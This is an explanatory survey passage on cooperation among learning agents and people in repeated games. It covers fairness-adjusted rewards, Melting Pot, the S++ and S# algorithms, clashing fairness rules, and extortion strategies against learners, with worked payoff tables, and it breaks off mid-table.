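Luck can also hide a betrayal. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's usual version of Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. They made a riskier version in which the other player has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but about nine times out of ten, scoring doesn't change the other player's rewards. In the usual version, a partner facing the reward-watching agent earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. In the risky version, over games of 1,000 steps, it earned 5.7 points more by defecting. For amTFT's partners, the advantage of cooperating hardly changed, from 2.6 points to 2.5. The luck would average out in a long enough game, but a defector may benefit before then.

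### Adding fairness to the reward

Another approach changes what the agents learn from. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. An agent in a group of N learns from this adjusted reward:

own reward − envy × (total by which others are ahead) / (N − 1) − guilt × (total by which the agent is ahead) / (N − 1)

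"Envy" and "guilt" are two weights applied to the differences between agents' recent rewards. The researchers got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has recently earned 4 points and the others none. A leader with the guilt term loses 0.05 × 16 / 4 = 0.2 at each step while the gap stays the same, and any other agent with the envy term loses 5 × 4 / 4 = 5.

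One of their two test games was Cleanup. Five agents collect apples from a field, each worth 1 point, but the apples grow only if the water supply is clean. Waste keeps building up, and an agent has to leave the field to clear it, which earns nothing. Each agent earns more if another does the cleaning, but if nobody does it, there are no apples to collect. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target.

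In Cleanup, ordinary learners failed to cooperate. When all five agents in a group had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more. Guilt helps because it immediately penalizes behavior that would otherwise do harm only later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. Envy did not help, since penalizing an agent for collecting apples does not teach it to clean.

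Envy worked better in Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby, and not at all once an area is stripped bare. A single envious agent among five could protect the apples by fining the others when they took too many, but the group lost a great deal to fines.

Guilty agents are easy to exploit. An agent with only the guilt term loses reward when it is ahead of the others, but not when it falls behind. A selfish agent can therefore stay in the apple field while the guilty ones clean, and nothing in their rewards encourages them to stop it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they found that guilt produced cooperation only when a large share of the group had the guilt term. Envious agents can defend themselves, at least in Harvest, but they lose a great deal by doing so.

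In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), agents compared how much they cleaned a shared river. An agent lost reward for cleaning less than the group average, and lost a much smaller amount for cleaning more. The researchers trained 120 such agents and also had 120 people play the game in groups of five. Both the agents and the people cleaned more, earned more, and relied more on taking turns when players could identify each other than when they were anonymous. Groups that took turns more also tended to earn more. The researchers programmed the agents' concern for reputation, but not the compromise of taking turns, which depends on everyone being able to see who has done their share.

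### Predicting the partner's reply

Both amTFT and inequity aversion need access to other agents' rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the agent's own rewards. A neural network learns from past play to predict how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. The agent then estimates the result's value to the partner by applying its own Q-function with the roles reversed.

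The agent learns two policies from these estimates. The cooperative one maximizes the agent's own value plus a multiple of the partner's estimated value, while the adversarial one subtracts the partner's value. The table below applies this to a single round with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, giving both players' values equal weight.

| | If the partner will cooperate | If the partner will defect |
|---|---|---|
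| **Cooperative score for cooperating** | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Cooperative score for defecting** | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| **Adversarial score for cooperating** | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| **Adversarial score for defecting** | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The cooperative policy favors cooperation even when it correctly predicts a defection, because it counts the defector's 4 points as a benefit. Morri and colleagues confirmed this problem by pairing an agent that had only the cooperative policy with a selfish agent trained by PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 points a round and the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

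The full method therefore switches between the two policies. The agent uses its own cooperative Q-function to track how far the partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the accumulated shortfall passes a threshold, the agent plays the adversarial policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. The idea comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT, which instead measures what the partner has gained and adjusts the length of the punishment accordingly.

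Two PPO agents earned a combined 2 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma, which means constant mutual defection. When a switching agent replaced one of them, the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the switching agent had learned its policies beforehand or learned them while playing. The PPO agent was still a selfish learner, but its partner's responses made cooperation more rewarding than defection. Other methods also model how the partner's learning algorithm will update the partner's policy.

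The results were weaker in the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. The best joint result is 20, but each player is tempted to name a number just below the other's. PPO pairs earned a combined 14. Pairs with a switching agent earned 19.3 if that agent had trained beforehand and 16.8 if it was still learning.

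Switching brought little benefit in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily disable each other with a zap. Pairs of PPO agents earned a combined 14, compared with 16 when one of the two was the switching agent and 18 when one was the purely cooperative agent. These differences are small relative to the variation between the five runs. The switching agent tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent did. Zapping is a poor punishment in this game because a disabled partner can't clean.

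The method has so far been limited to two players, where it is clear whom to punish. Morri and colleagues set the threshold and the punishment's length by hand. The role reversal assumes that both players face roughly the same game, although the method still worked between copies of the agent when their payoffs differed in size. In the switching experiments, the partner was always a PPO learner, which can discover that cooperation increases its reward. A partner that never learns could exploit the agent again after every punishment, as it can with amTFT.

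### Meeting strangers

Most of these agents trained with copies of themselves or with a fixed group. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests to find out whether cooperation learned in one population continues with another. Developers can train their agents in a simulated world for as long as they like, but the agents get no further training once the test places them in that world with unfamiliar agents. In some tests the unfamiliar agents are the minority and the trained group has to cope with them, while in others the trained agents are the minority and have to fit in with the unfamiliar group's habits.

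Melting Pot also draws the tested agents at random from their population, which can break up a division of labour. Suppose a population has five policies, as in Hughes and colleagues' guilty groups, and only two of them ever clean. If the test draws five agents independently, the chance that none of them will clean and nobody will get any apples is (3/5)⁵, or about 8%. Another Melting Pot test fills the whole group with copies of one policy, which raises the chance of having no cleaner to 60%.

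Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximize the group's total reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained on their own rewards. Hughes and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that training on a group reward fits agents too closely to their training partners. An agent that has only met partners with the same goal also has no reason to learn to deal with a selfish one.

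A public contest in 2023 used four Melting Pot games, including Clean Up and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used 51 scenarios they had not seen. Eight teams beat the best existing baseline agent. Their methods included reward changes, imitation learning and hand-written rules. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest that also tested agents in unseen scenarios, this time with agents built on language models.

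An agent could score well in the 2023 contest by taking advantage of strangers instead of cooperating with them, because the score was the average reward of the tested agents and left out what the strangers earned. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used a statistical model to estimate each entry's cooperative abilities from its results and the kinds of cooperation each scenario required. The top entries tended to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries appeared to be better cooperators. The winning entry used a hard-coded policy tailored to the particular games.

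## An algorithm that learns to compromise with people: S#

Lerer and Peysakhovich's amTFT assumes that there is essentially one way to cooperate. In many conflicts there are several, and each party prefers a different one. An algorithm called S++ calculates a range of compromises before play begins, then uses its rewards to learn which ones its partner will accept. Its successor, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), also exchanges messages with the partner. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues tested S++ and S# with other algorithms and with people.

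### The Nash bargaining solution

Crandall and colleagues needed a definition of cooperation that applies to any two-player game, and they chose the Nash bargaining solution. It starts from each player's maximin value, the highest average payoff the player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. The solution is the outcome that maximizes

(player 1's payoff − player 1's maximin value) × (player 2's payoff − player 2's maximin value).

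In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation therefore scores (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. Taking turns exploiting each other gives each player an average of 2, which scores only (2 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 1, so the solution is mutual cooperation.

In other games, the solution is to take turns. In the Block Game, two players alternately pick from nine blocks until each has three. A player whose blocks form a valid set, such as three of the same shape, scores the sum of the numbers on them. Otherwise, the player loses points. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the study, gives the scores for the main outcomes. Both players can collect sets worth 18, or one can take all the squares for 40 and leave the other with 10. The products below assume maximin values of 0.

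| Outcome | Average points | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both collect a medium set every round | 18, 18 | 324 |
| The same player always gets the squares | 40, 10 | 400 |
| One player gets the squares in two rounds out of three | 30, 20 | 600 |
| The players alternate | 25, 25 | 625 |

Alternating has the highest product, and it would still come first if both players could guarantee themselves the same higher amount.

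### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ comes from Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*. It works from a description of the game that includes both players' payoffs:

1. Before the game, S++ computes a set of strategies, many of them built on a different compromise between the players.
2. It calculates each strategy's potential, meaning the average payoff it could earn if the partner went along with it. It then sets aside every strategy whose potential is below its current aspiration level.
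3. It picks one of the remaining strategies and follows it for several rounds.
4. It moves its aspiration level toward the average payoff from those rounds and goes back to step 2.

S++ finds the compromises by maximizing a weighted sum of the two players' payoffs, using many weights. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, equal weights produce mutual cooperation. A weight of 0.9 on its own payoff produces the outcome where S++ gets 4 and the partner gets 0, and a weight of 0.1 produces the reverse. S++ also considers alternating between two of these outcomes. For example, alternating between mutual cooperation and exploiting the partner yields an average of 3.5 for S++ and 1.5 for the partner. It ignores longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to recognize.

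The version that played with people kept five compromises, ranging from fair to lopsided, and built two strategies on each. One plays its part of the deal. The other does too, but punishes a partner that deviates until the partner has lost more than it gained by deviating. The set also included a strategy that secures the maximin value and a reinforcement learner that learns the best reply to the partner's behavior.

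The aspiration level is a weighted average of its old value and recent payoffs:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over the last m rounds

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. Crandall set it to 0.99 and started the aspiration at the highest potential of any strategy. Suppose that potential is 3.5, which comes from the deal in which S++ exploits its partner every second round. If the partner refuses and both defect for four rounds, the aspiration falls to 0.961 × 3.5 + 0.039 × 1, or about 3.4. Mutual cooperation has a potential of only 3, so it is not yet an option. It becomes one after about 23 rounds of mutual defection, when the aspiration drops below 3.

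In S++, the aspiration level mainly determines which long-term plans are worth trying, whereas in the Bush–Mosteller model it determined whether a player repeated a single move. It also affects step 3, because S++ keeps a strategy whose payoff meets the aspiration level and is more likely to replace a strategy the further its payoff falls below that level.

Crandall compared S++ with algorithms that choose among the same strategies without first discarding any. Those algorithms spent many early rounds sampling poor strategies, and their frequent switching made it hard for a partner to reach a deal with them. S++ tries fewer strategies, so its behavior is easier to predict. Crandall also added a safeguard against exploitation. If the algorithm's total payoff falls too far below what it would have earned by getting its maximin value every round, it plays only the strategy that secures that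 value. This limits how much it can lose to a partner who always defects.

S++ calculates the possible deals, so it does not have to discover cooperation by trial and error as a Q-learner does. This makes it fast, but the calculation depends on the partner's payoffs. Crandall tested the effect of errors by adding noise to S++'s and other algorithms' estimates of those payoffs. S++ did only slightly worse, while algorithms that had computed a single deal in advance did much worse.

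### A tournament of 25 algorithms

There are 144 distinct types of game in which two players each have two actions and a strict ranking of the four outcomes. Crandall and colleagues paired 25 algorithms with each other across these games, for 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in a simulated evolving population. S++ came first or second on every measure at every game length. The table shows some of the results.

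| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff: 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean rank, all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Generalized tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 (minimizes regret) | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |
| Random choice | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 |

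Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in the other games. They also fell in the rankings as games got longer, because they don't adapt to their partners. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, never stops offering cooperation to a constant defector. Q-learning moved up in the longest games, where it had time to learn.

Methods that minimize regret did poorly for another reason. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by always using the best single strategy, assuming its partner would have made the same moves. Crandall shows that this assumption fails against tit-for-tat. Over 20 rounds with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a constant cooperator earns 3 a round and a constant defector 1.15. But the cooperator has a regret of 1 a round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned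 4 each time. The defector has no regret, because defection was the best reply to every move tit-for-tat made. A player that minimizes regret would therefore choose the strategy that earns less than half as much. Regret minimization is central to champion poker programs, but poker players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

The rankings are based on payoffs, regardless of how an algorithm gets them. Bully, which insists on the deal that is best for itself, tied with S++ for the highest average payoff in the longest games.

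### Accepting and imposing unfair terms

S++ can end up with the better or the worse part of an unfair deal. Crandall and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which each player can stand firm or give way. In the version Crandall used in 2014, each player gets 0.84 if both give way. If only one stands firm, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.33. If both stand firm, both get 0.

When S++ played a copy of itself, each first tried to bully the other, then switched to a fair strategy when that failed. Against Bully, it learned to give way, which was its best reply. Bully never learns, so refusing would not have won better terms and would have left S++ with even less. S++ in turn bullied a weaker learner, which based its choices on the previous two rounds and came to accept the smaller payoff. An older algorithm without the step that discards low-potential strategies did not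 consistently get this result. S++ keeps trying for a high payoff until experience lowers its aspiration, which doesn't happen when its partner gives in early.

### Talking to people

In an initial study, Crandall and colleagues paired S++ with people in four repeated games, each lasting at least 50 rounds. The pairs reached the Nash bargaining solution in less than 30% of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with each other in these games either.

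Earlier research had found that people cooperate more if they can use cheap talk, which means non-binding messages that don't directly affect the payoffs. The researchers therefore added messages to S++ and called the result S#. At the start of each round, S# can send phrases from a fixed list, chosen according to the strategy it is following. When it follows a strategy that punishes deviations, it proposes a deal and threatens to punish the partner for breaking it. In later messages, it praises the partner for complying, complains about a deviation, announces a punishment or offers forgiveness. Neuroscience News gives "Sweet. We are getting rich!" and "You will pay for that!" as examples.

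S# also responds to its partner's proposals by narrowing its choice to strategies that fit the latest one, if at least one of those strategies meets its aspiration level. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can accept a proposal of mutual cooperation once its aspiration level is 3 or lower. A dishonest partner could exploit this by proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# gives less weight to proposals from partners who break their word. It also stops sending messages if the partner keeps ignoring its proposals.

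Across three studies by Crandall and colleagues, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game without knowing whether their partner was human. Exchanging messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, although it sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

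Pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people or mixed pairs. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as people who could send them. S# usually stayed with a cooperative deal once it reached one. Many people left theirs, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and many broke promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people could have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had kept their promises and continued to cooperate, assuming they otherwise played the same way.

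Talk between people can be mostly honest despite these broken promises. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg had people announce their next move in a repeated game where moves sometimes went wrong. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally.

The evidence for S# covers only five games with people. Participants in the final study had to use S#'s list of phrases, so they could not argue for a deal in their own words, as people can when they bargain with a language model.

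### When S# cannot speak

Without messages, S# is the same algorithm as S++ and often fails to cooperate with people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) investigated why, using a version of the Block Game called the Block Dilemma. Participants played 15 rounds for real money. The table shows the most typical result for each kind of pair.

| Pair | With communication | Without communication |
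|---|---|---|
| Two people | Alternate who gets the squares | Both collect medium sets |
| Two copies of S# | Alternate | Alternate |
| A person and S# | Alternate | Fight, so that both often lose money |

None of the ten pairs of people who couldn't talk ever alternated. They usually cooperated by collecting medium sets, and each person earned an average of $0.67 a round, compared with $1.08 for people who could talk. Alternating is risky because one player has to let the other have the squares first. Without talking, that player can't tell whether the partner will return the favor or treat it as a sign of weakness.

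S# ruled out the safer deal because its potential was below the initial aspiration level. The same could happen in the Block Game. Suppose S# has an aspiration of 25, the average from alternating, and a λ of 0.99. Even if it earned nothing for 15 rounds, its aspiration would fall only to 21.5, still above the 18 points from a medium set. The game would end before S# considered the medium set, which most silent pairs of people choose.

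Whiting and colleagues had 45 people play with a robot that used S#. When the robot gave no signals, the pairs cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, and just three of twelve people alternated with it for at least two rounds in a row. The cooperation rate more than doubled when the robot stated its plans, and also when it used only facial expressions and remarks about its feelings. The benefit of communication may therefore not come entirely from coordinating plans.

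People may have been less willing to cooperate with a machine. To test this, the researchers had ten more participants play in silence with a person who was secretly following S#'s instructions. The results resembled those with the silent robot. Participants fought more than pairs of ordinary people did and earned about half as much, which suggests that S#'s strategy was the main problem. But with only ten pairs in each group, the difference in overall cooperation was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

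The robot also asked for more than people did. In 12 of the 22 games where it stated its plans, it proposed always getting the squares, while people made the equivalent demand in only four. Across all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 a round and its human partners $0.61.

S# took more risk here than people did. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kasberger and colleagues found that algorithms cooperated less than people when cooperation was very risky. How much risk an algorithm takes therefore depends on its learning method and the game, and people can't assume it will take the same risks they would.

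### When two fair deals conflict

Two agents can fail to cooperate even if their designers have trained both to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which two people choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
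|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A rule that maximizes the total payoff selects Bach, with 5 points against 4. A rule that favors the worse-off player selects Stravinsky, because that player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash bargaining solution is to divide the rounds equally between the concerts, which gives the players averages of 3 and 1.5. The product of these averages is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

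Each rule treats the players impartially. But if one company trains its agent to maximize the total and another trains its agent to help the worse-off player, the first agent will always choose Bach and the second Stravinsky. Both will earn 0, although going to either concert together would have been better for both. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't cause this problem, because all three rules select mutual cooperation.

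Stastny and colleagues trained agents with a version of amTFT that can use different fairness rules, then paired agents from separate training runs. The pairs usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coins game. In the concert game and a lopsided version of Coins, they did slightly worse if they had trained on the same rule and much worse if they had trained on different ones. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that takes the partner's learning into account, had similar failures in the concert game. Different training runs settled on different concerts, although the agents had no fairness rule.

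In the lopsided Coins game, two players can collect a shared coin by moving onto it together, but one gains more from it than the other. Always collecting the shared coin produces the highest combined reward. A rule that penalizes inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a separate coin instead. An agent trained to maximize the combined reward can mistake this for defection and punish it, even though its partner is following a fair rule.

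### Switching between fairness rules

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues give an agent several acceptable fairness rules. The agent starts with one and watches its partner. If the partner appears to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behavior that it classifies as real defection.

The researchers scored each pair in the lopsided Coins game on a scale where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two rules.

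| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts only highest total | Second agent accepts only reduced inequality | Second agent accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Only reduced inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed in only one of the two pairings of inflexible agents with different rules, probably because the game is lopsided. If the player who benefits more from the shared coin accepts less inequality, and the other only maximizes the total, neither tries to get a better deal for itself. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91.

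But flexible agents are easier to exploit. In the concert game, suppose player 1 accepts either concert, while player 2 accepts only Stravinsky. Player 1 will keep changing its rule until they both choose Stravinsky, so it gets 2 points a round instead of the 4 it would get if they both chose Bach. A designer who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents with different rules will get nothing.

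Stastny and colleagues argue that better design cannot fully remove this trade-off. Suppose each fairness rule has a pair of equilibrium strategies, and player 1 follows the Bach rule while player 2 follows the Stravinsky rule. Player 1 can't average more than the 2 it would get under the Stravinsky rule, because otherwise it could gain by deviating from that rule's equilibrium. For the same reason, player 2 can't average more than the 1 it would get under the Bach rule. Together they can earn at most 3 a round, although agreeing on either concert would give them at least 4. To do better with partners who follow other rules, an agent has to give up its equilibrium strategy, and a partner can then exploit it.

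## Partners that exploit a learner: extortion strategies

A stubborn player can exploit a flexible one by insisting on its favorite deal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can also exploit its partner while appearing to reciprocate. It cooperates less often than the partner does, but often enough that the partner still gains by cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that such a player can force the two players' long-run average payoffs to satisfy a linear equation it has chosen, whatever the partner does. They named strategies that do this zero-determinant strategies, after a step in their proof.

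### How one player fixes the terms

An extortion strategy enforces this relation:

own average − P = χ × (partner's average − P)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor χ of 3, the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times its partner's.

The extortioner sets its probability of cooperating in the next round based on the payoffs in the current one. It starts from 1 if it has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected, then adds φ × [(extortioner's payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)]. The expression in square brackets measures how far the outcome departs from the target, and φ is a small number, here 1/20.

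| Last round (extortioner's move first) | Departure from the target | Change in cooperation | Probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cooperated, partner defected | −1 − 3 × 3 = −10 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defected, partner cooperated | 3 − 3 × (−1) = 6 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the changes must average out to zero. Each change is 1/20 of the departure from the target, so the departures also average out to zero, which gives the extortioner the relation it wanted. This holds for any partner, even one that remembers the last thousand rounds or constantly changes strategy.

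Press and Dyson derived the same result differently. When both players remember one round, their strategies determine how often each outcome occurs in the long run. Any weighted sum of the two average payoffs is proportional to a determinant, a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. One column of the grid depends only on the first player's strategy, and another contains the weighted payoffs. If the first player makes those two columns match, the determinant is zero, and so is the weighted sum.

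With these payoffs, φ can be at most 1/10. At that limit, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Tit-for-tat, which differs only in always cooperating after its partner cooperates, belongs to the same family. Its extortion factor is 1, so both players get equal payoffs.

A player can also fix its partner's average payoff at any level from 1 to 3. For example, cooperating with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 after the four outcomes in the table keeps the partner's average at exactly 2 points a round. A partner that learns from its average reward has nothing to learn, since every policy earns the same. The player can't fix its own payoff this way. With this strategy, it averages 3.33 points against a partner that always cooperates and 0.67 against one that always defects.

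These results apply to endless games. If any round may be the last, the player needs enough rounds to correct departures from the target payoff relation. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) derived the minimum discount factor, here the probability of another round, needed to enforce any such relation. For an extortion factor of 3 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their formula gives 0.6, or an average game length of 2.5 rounds. They also proved that a longer memory does not let a player enforce any more relations. Tit-for-tat guarantees equal payoffs only in an endless game, because a finite game can end before the player responds to the partner's last defection.

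### Why reward leads the learner to give in

If a learner cooperates at a fixed rate, the extortioner with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 will, in the long run, cooperate 60% as often as the learner.

| Learner cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Learner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 15% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 30% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 45% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
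| 100% | 60% | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Every step toward full cooperation raises the learner's payoff, so a learner that follows its own reward ends up cooperating fully (the last row). It then earns less than the 3 points each player would get from mutual cooperation, while the extortioner earns more than 3.

Each time the learner cooperates, it immediately gives up 1 point. Its cooperation raises the extortioner's probability of cooperating by 0.3 in the next round, by 0.15 in the round after that, and so on, which adds up to 0.6 extra cooperative moves on average. Each cooperative move by the extortioner is worth 3 points to the learner, so the learner gets back an average of 1.8 points for the 1 it gave up.

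Because the return comes later, cooperating against this strategy is worthwhile only if the learner's discount factor is above about 0.71. A less patient learner would do best to defect every round, and both players would get 1. The Bush–Mosteller learner ignores the future, and when its aspiration is 2, it never settles on full cooperation with an extortioner. Even when it always cooperates, it gets 0 in 40% of rounds, and each 0 makes it less likely to cooperate again.

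Press and Dyson tested a learner that improves its strategy in small steps, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion factor of 5. They tried ten versions that differed in how easily the learner could change each part of its strategy. In all ten, the extortioner ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 points a round, and the learner got 1.59.

Chen and Zinger later proved that a learner can't get stuck before it reaches full cooperation if 2P < S + T < 2R, according to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021). Payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 satisfy this condition (2 < 4 < 6), so every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising leads to full cooperation. Mirani and McAvoy found games outside this range in which learners stopped at a strategy that no small change could improve, although a better one existed. Learners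 could also get stuck inside the range if the fixed player used a strategy from outside the zero-determinant family. Noise in the learning or the play reduced some of these problems.

An extortioner can gain only so much, because it must give the learner a reason to cooperate. With an extortion factor of 10, a fully cooperative learner gets only 1.26 points a round and the extortioner gets 3.58. As the factor grows further, the extortioner's payoff approaches 3.67, but the learner's approaches 1, which it could get by defecting. Two extortioners also do badly against each other. Neither cooperates after mutual defection, so they eventually defect forever.

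In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained by reinforcement learning against naive learners found strategies very similar to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies, without being given the formula. When both sides learn to influence each other, mutual extortion can lead to cooperation.

### Planning against a no-regret learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied the payoff a planner can secure against no-regret learners in almost any two-player game. This broad class includes every learner whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

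The planner's benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to an action, or to a random mix of actions, before the partner chose its best reply. Deng and colleagues proved that a planner can get arbitrarily close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. In every round, the planner plays the mix it would have committed to, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is clearly the learner's best. Any other reply adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose one only in a vanishing share of rounds.

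In the concert game, a planner playing as player 1 gets its favorite concert by going to Bach every time. A no-regret player 2 learns to go to Bach too, so player 1 gets 4 points a round and player 2 gets 1, instead of the 2 it would get if both went to Stravinsky. The planner never has to threaten the learner or react to anything it does.

The theorem assumes that none of the learner's actions has an alternative that is always at least as good. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more points than cooperating, whatever the partner does in that round. Every round of cooperation therefore adds to the learner's regret, as it did against tit-for-tat. As a result, a no-regret learner that compares only cooperating and defecting will defect almost always, even against an extortioner. It avoids extortion, but it gets 1 point a round instead of 1.8.

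If the learner has three or more actions, a planner can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value. In this version of Deng and colleagues' example, the planner chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the planner's points are listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0, but suppose the learner always picks the column with the best total so far and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The planner plays Top for the first 500 rounds, so the learner chooses Left and builds up 50 points there. The planner then switches to Bottom. After 50 more rounds, Left's total has fallen to zero, and the learner moves to Right, whose total has stayed at zero. Middle would now give the learner 1 point a round, but its total is still far below zero from the first half and recovers only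 at the very end. The planner therefore collects 2 points a round for about 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

The learner ends with no regret, because no single column would have earned it more than its actual total of 0. Its mistake shows up only in the rounds when it played Right, where Middle would have earned it about 450 points. A stricter standard, no swap regret, tests whether the learner would have earned more by replacing one action with another in every round where it played that action. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, a planner can't get more than the Stackelberg value per round from a learner that meets this standard.

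A planner that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover the right commitment by playing. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that this is possible, but the number of rounds it takes can grow exponentially with the number of actions. With two or more learners, the original guarantee can fail even if the planner knows the game. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample and proves a weaker guarantee, which allows the learners' replies to be correlated.

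### How people respond to extortion

People also learn from payoffs, but they may care about more than their own. Press and Dyson expected that a partner who understood that the extortioner could change its strategy would treat the situation as an ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with less. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might then offer better terms.

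Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0. Some programs used extortion factors of 3 or 1.5. Others were generous, bearing the larger share of the shortfall whenever payoffs fell below those for mutual cooperation. The students would have earned the most against every program by cooperating in every round.

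Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners and 67.7% against the generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did.

| Program | Program's average per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 |
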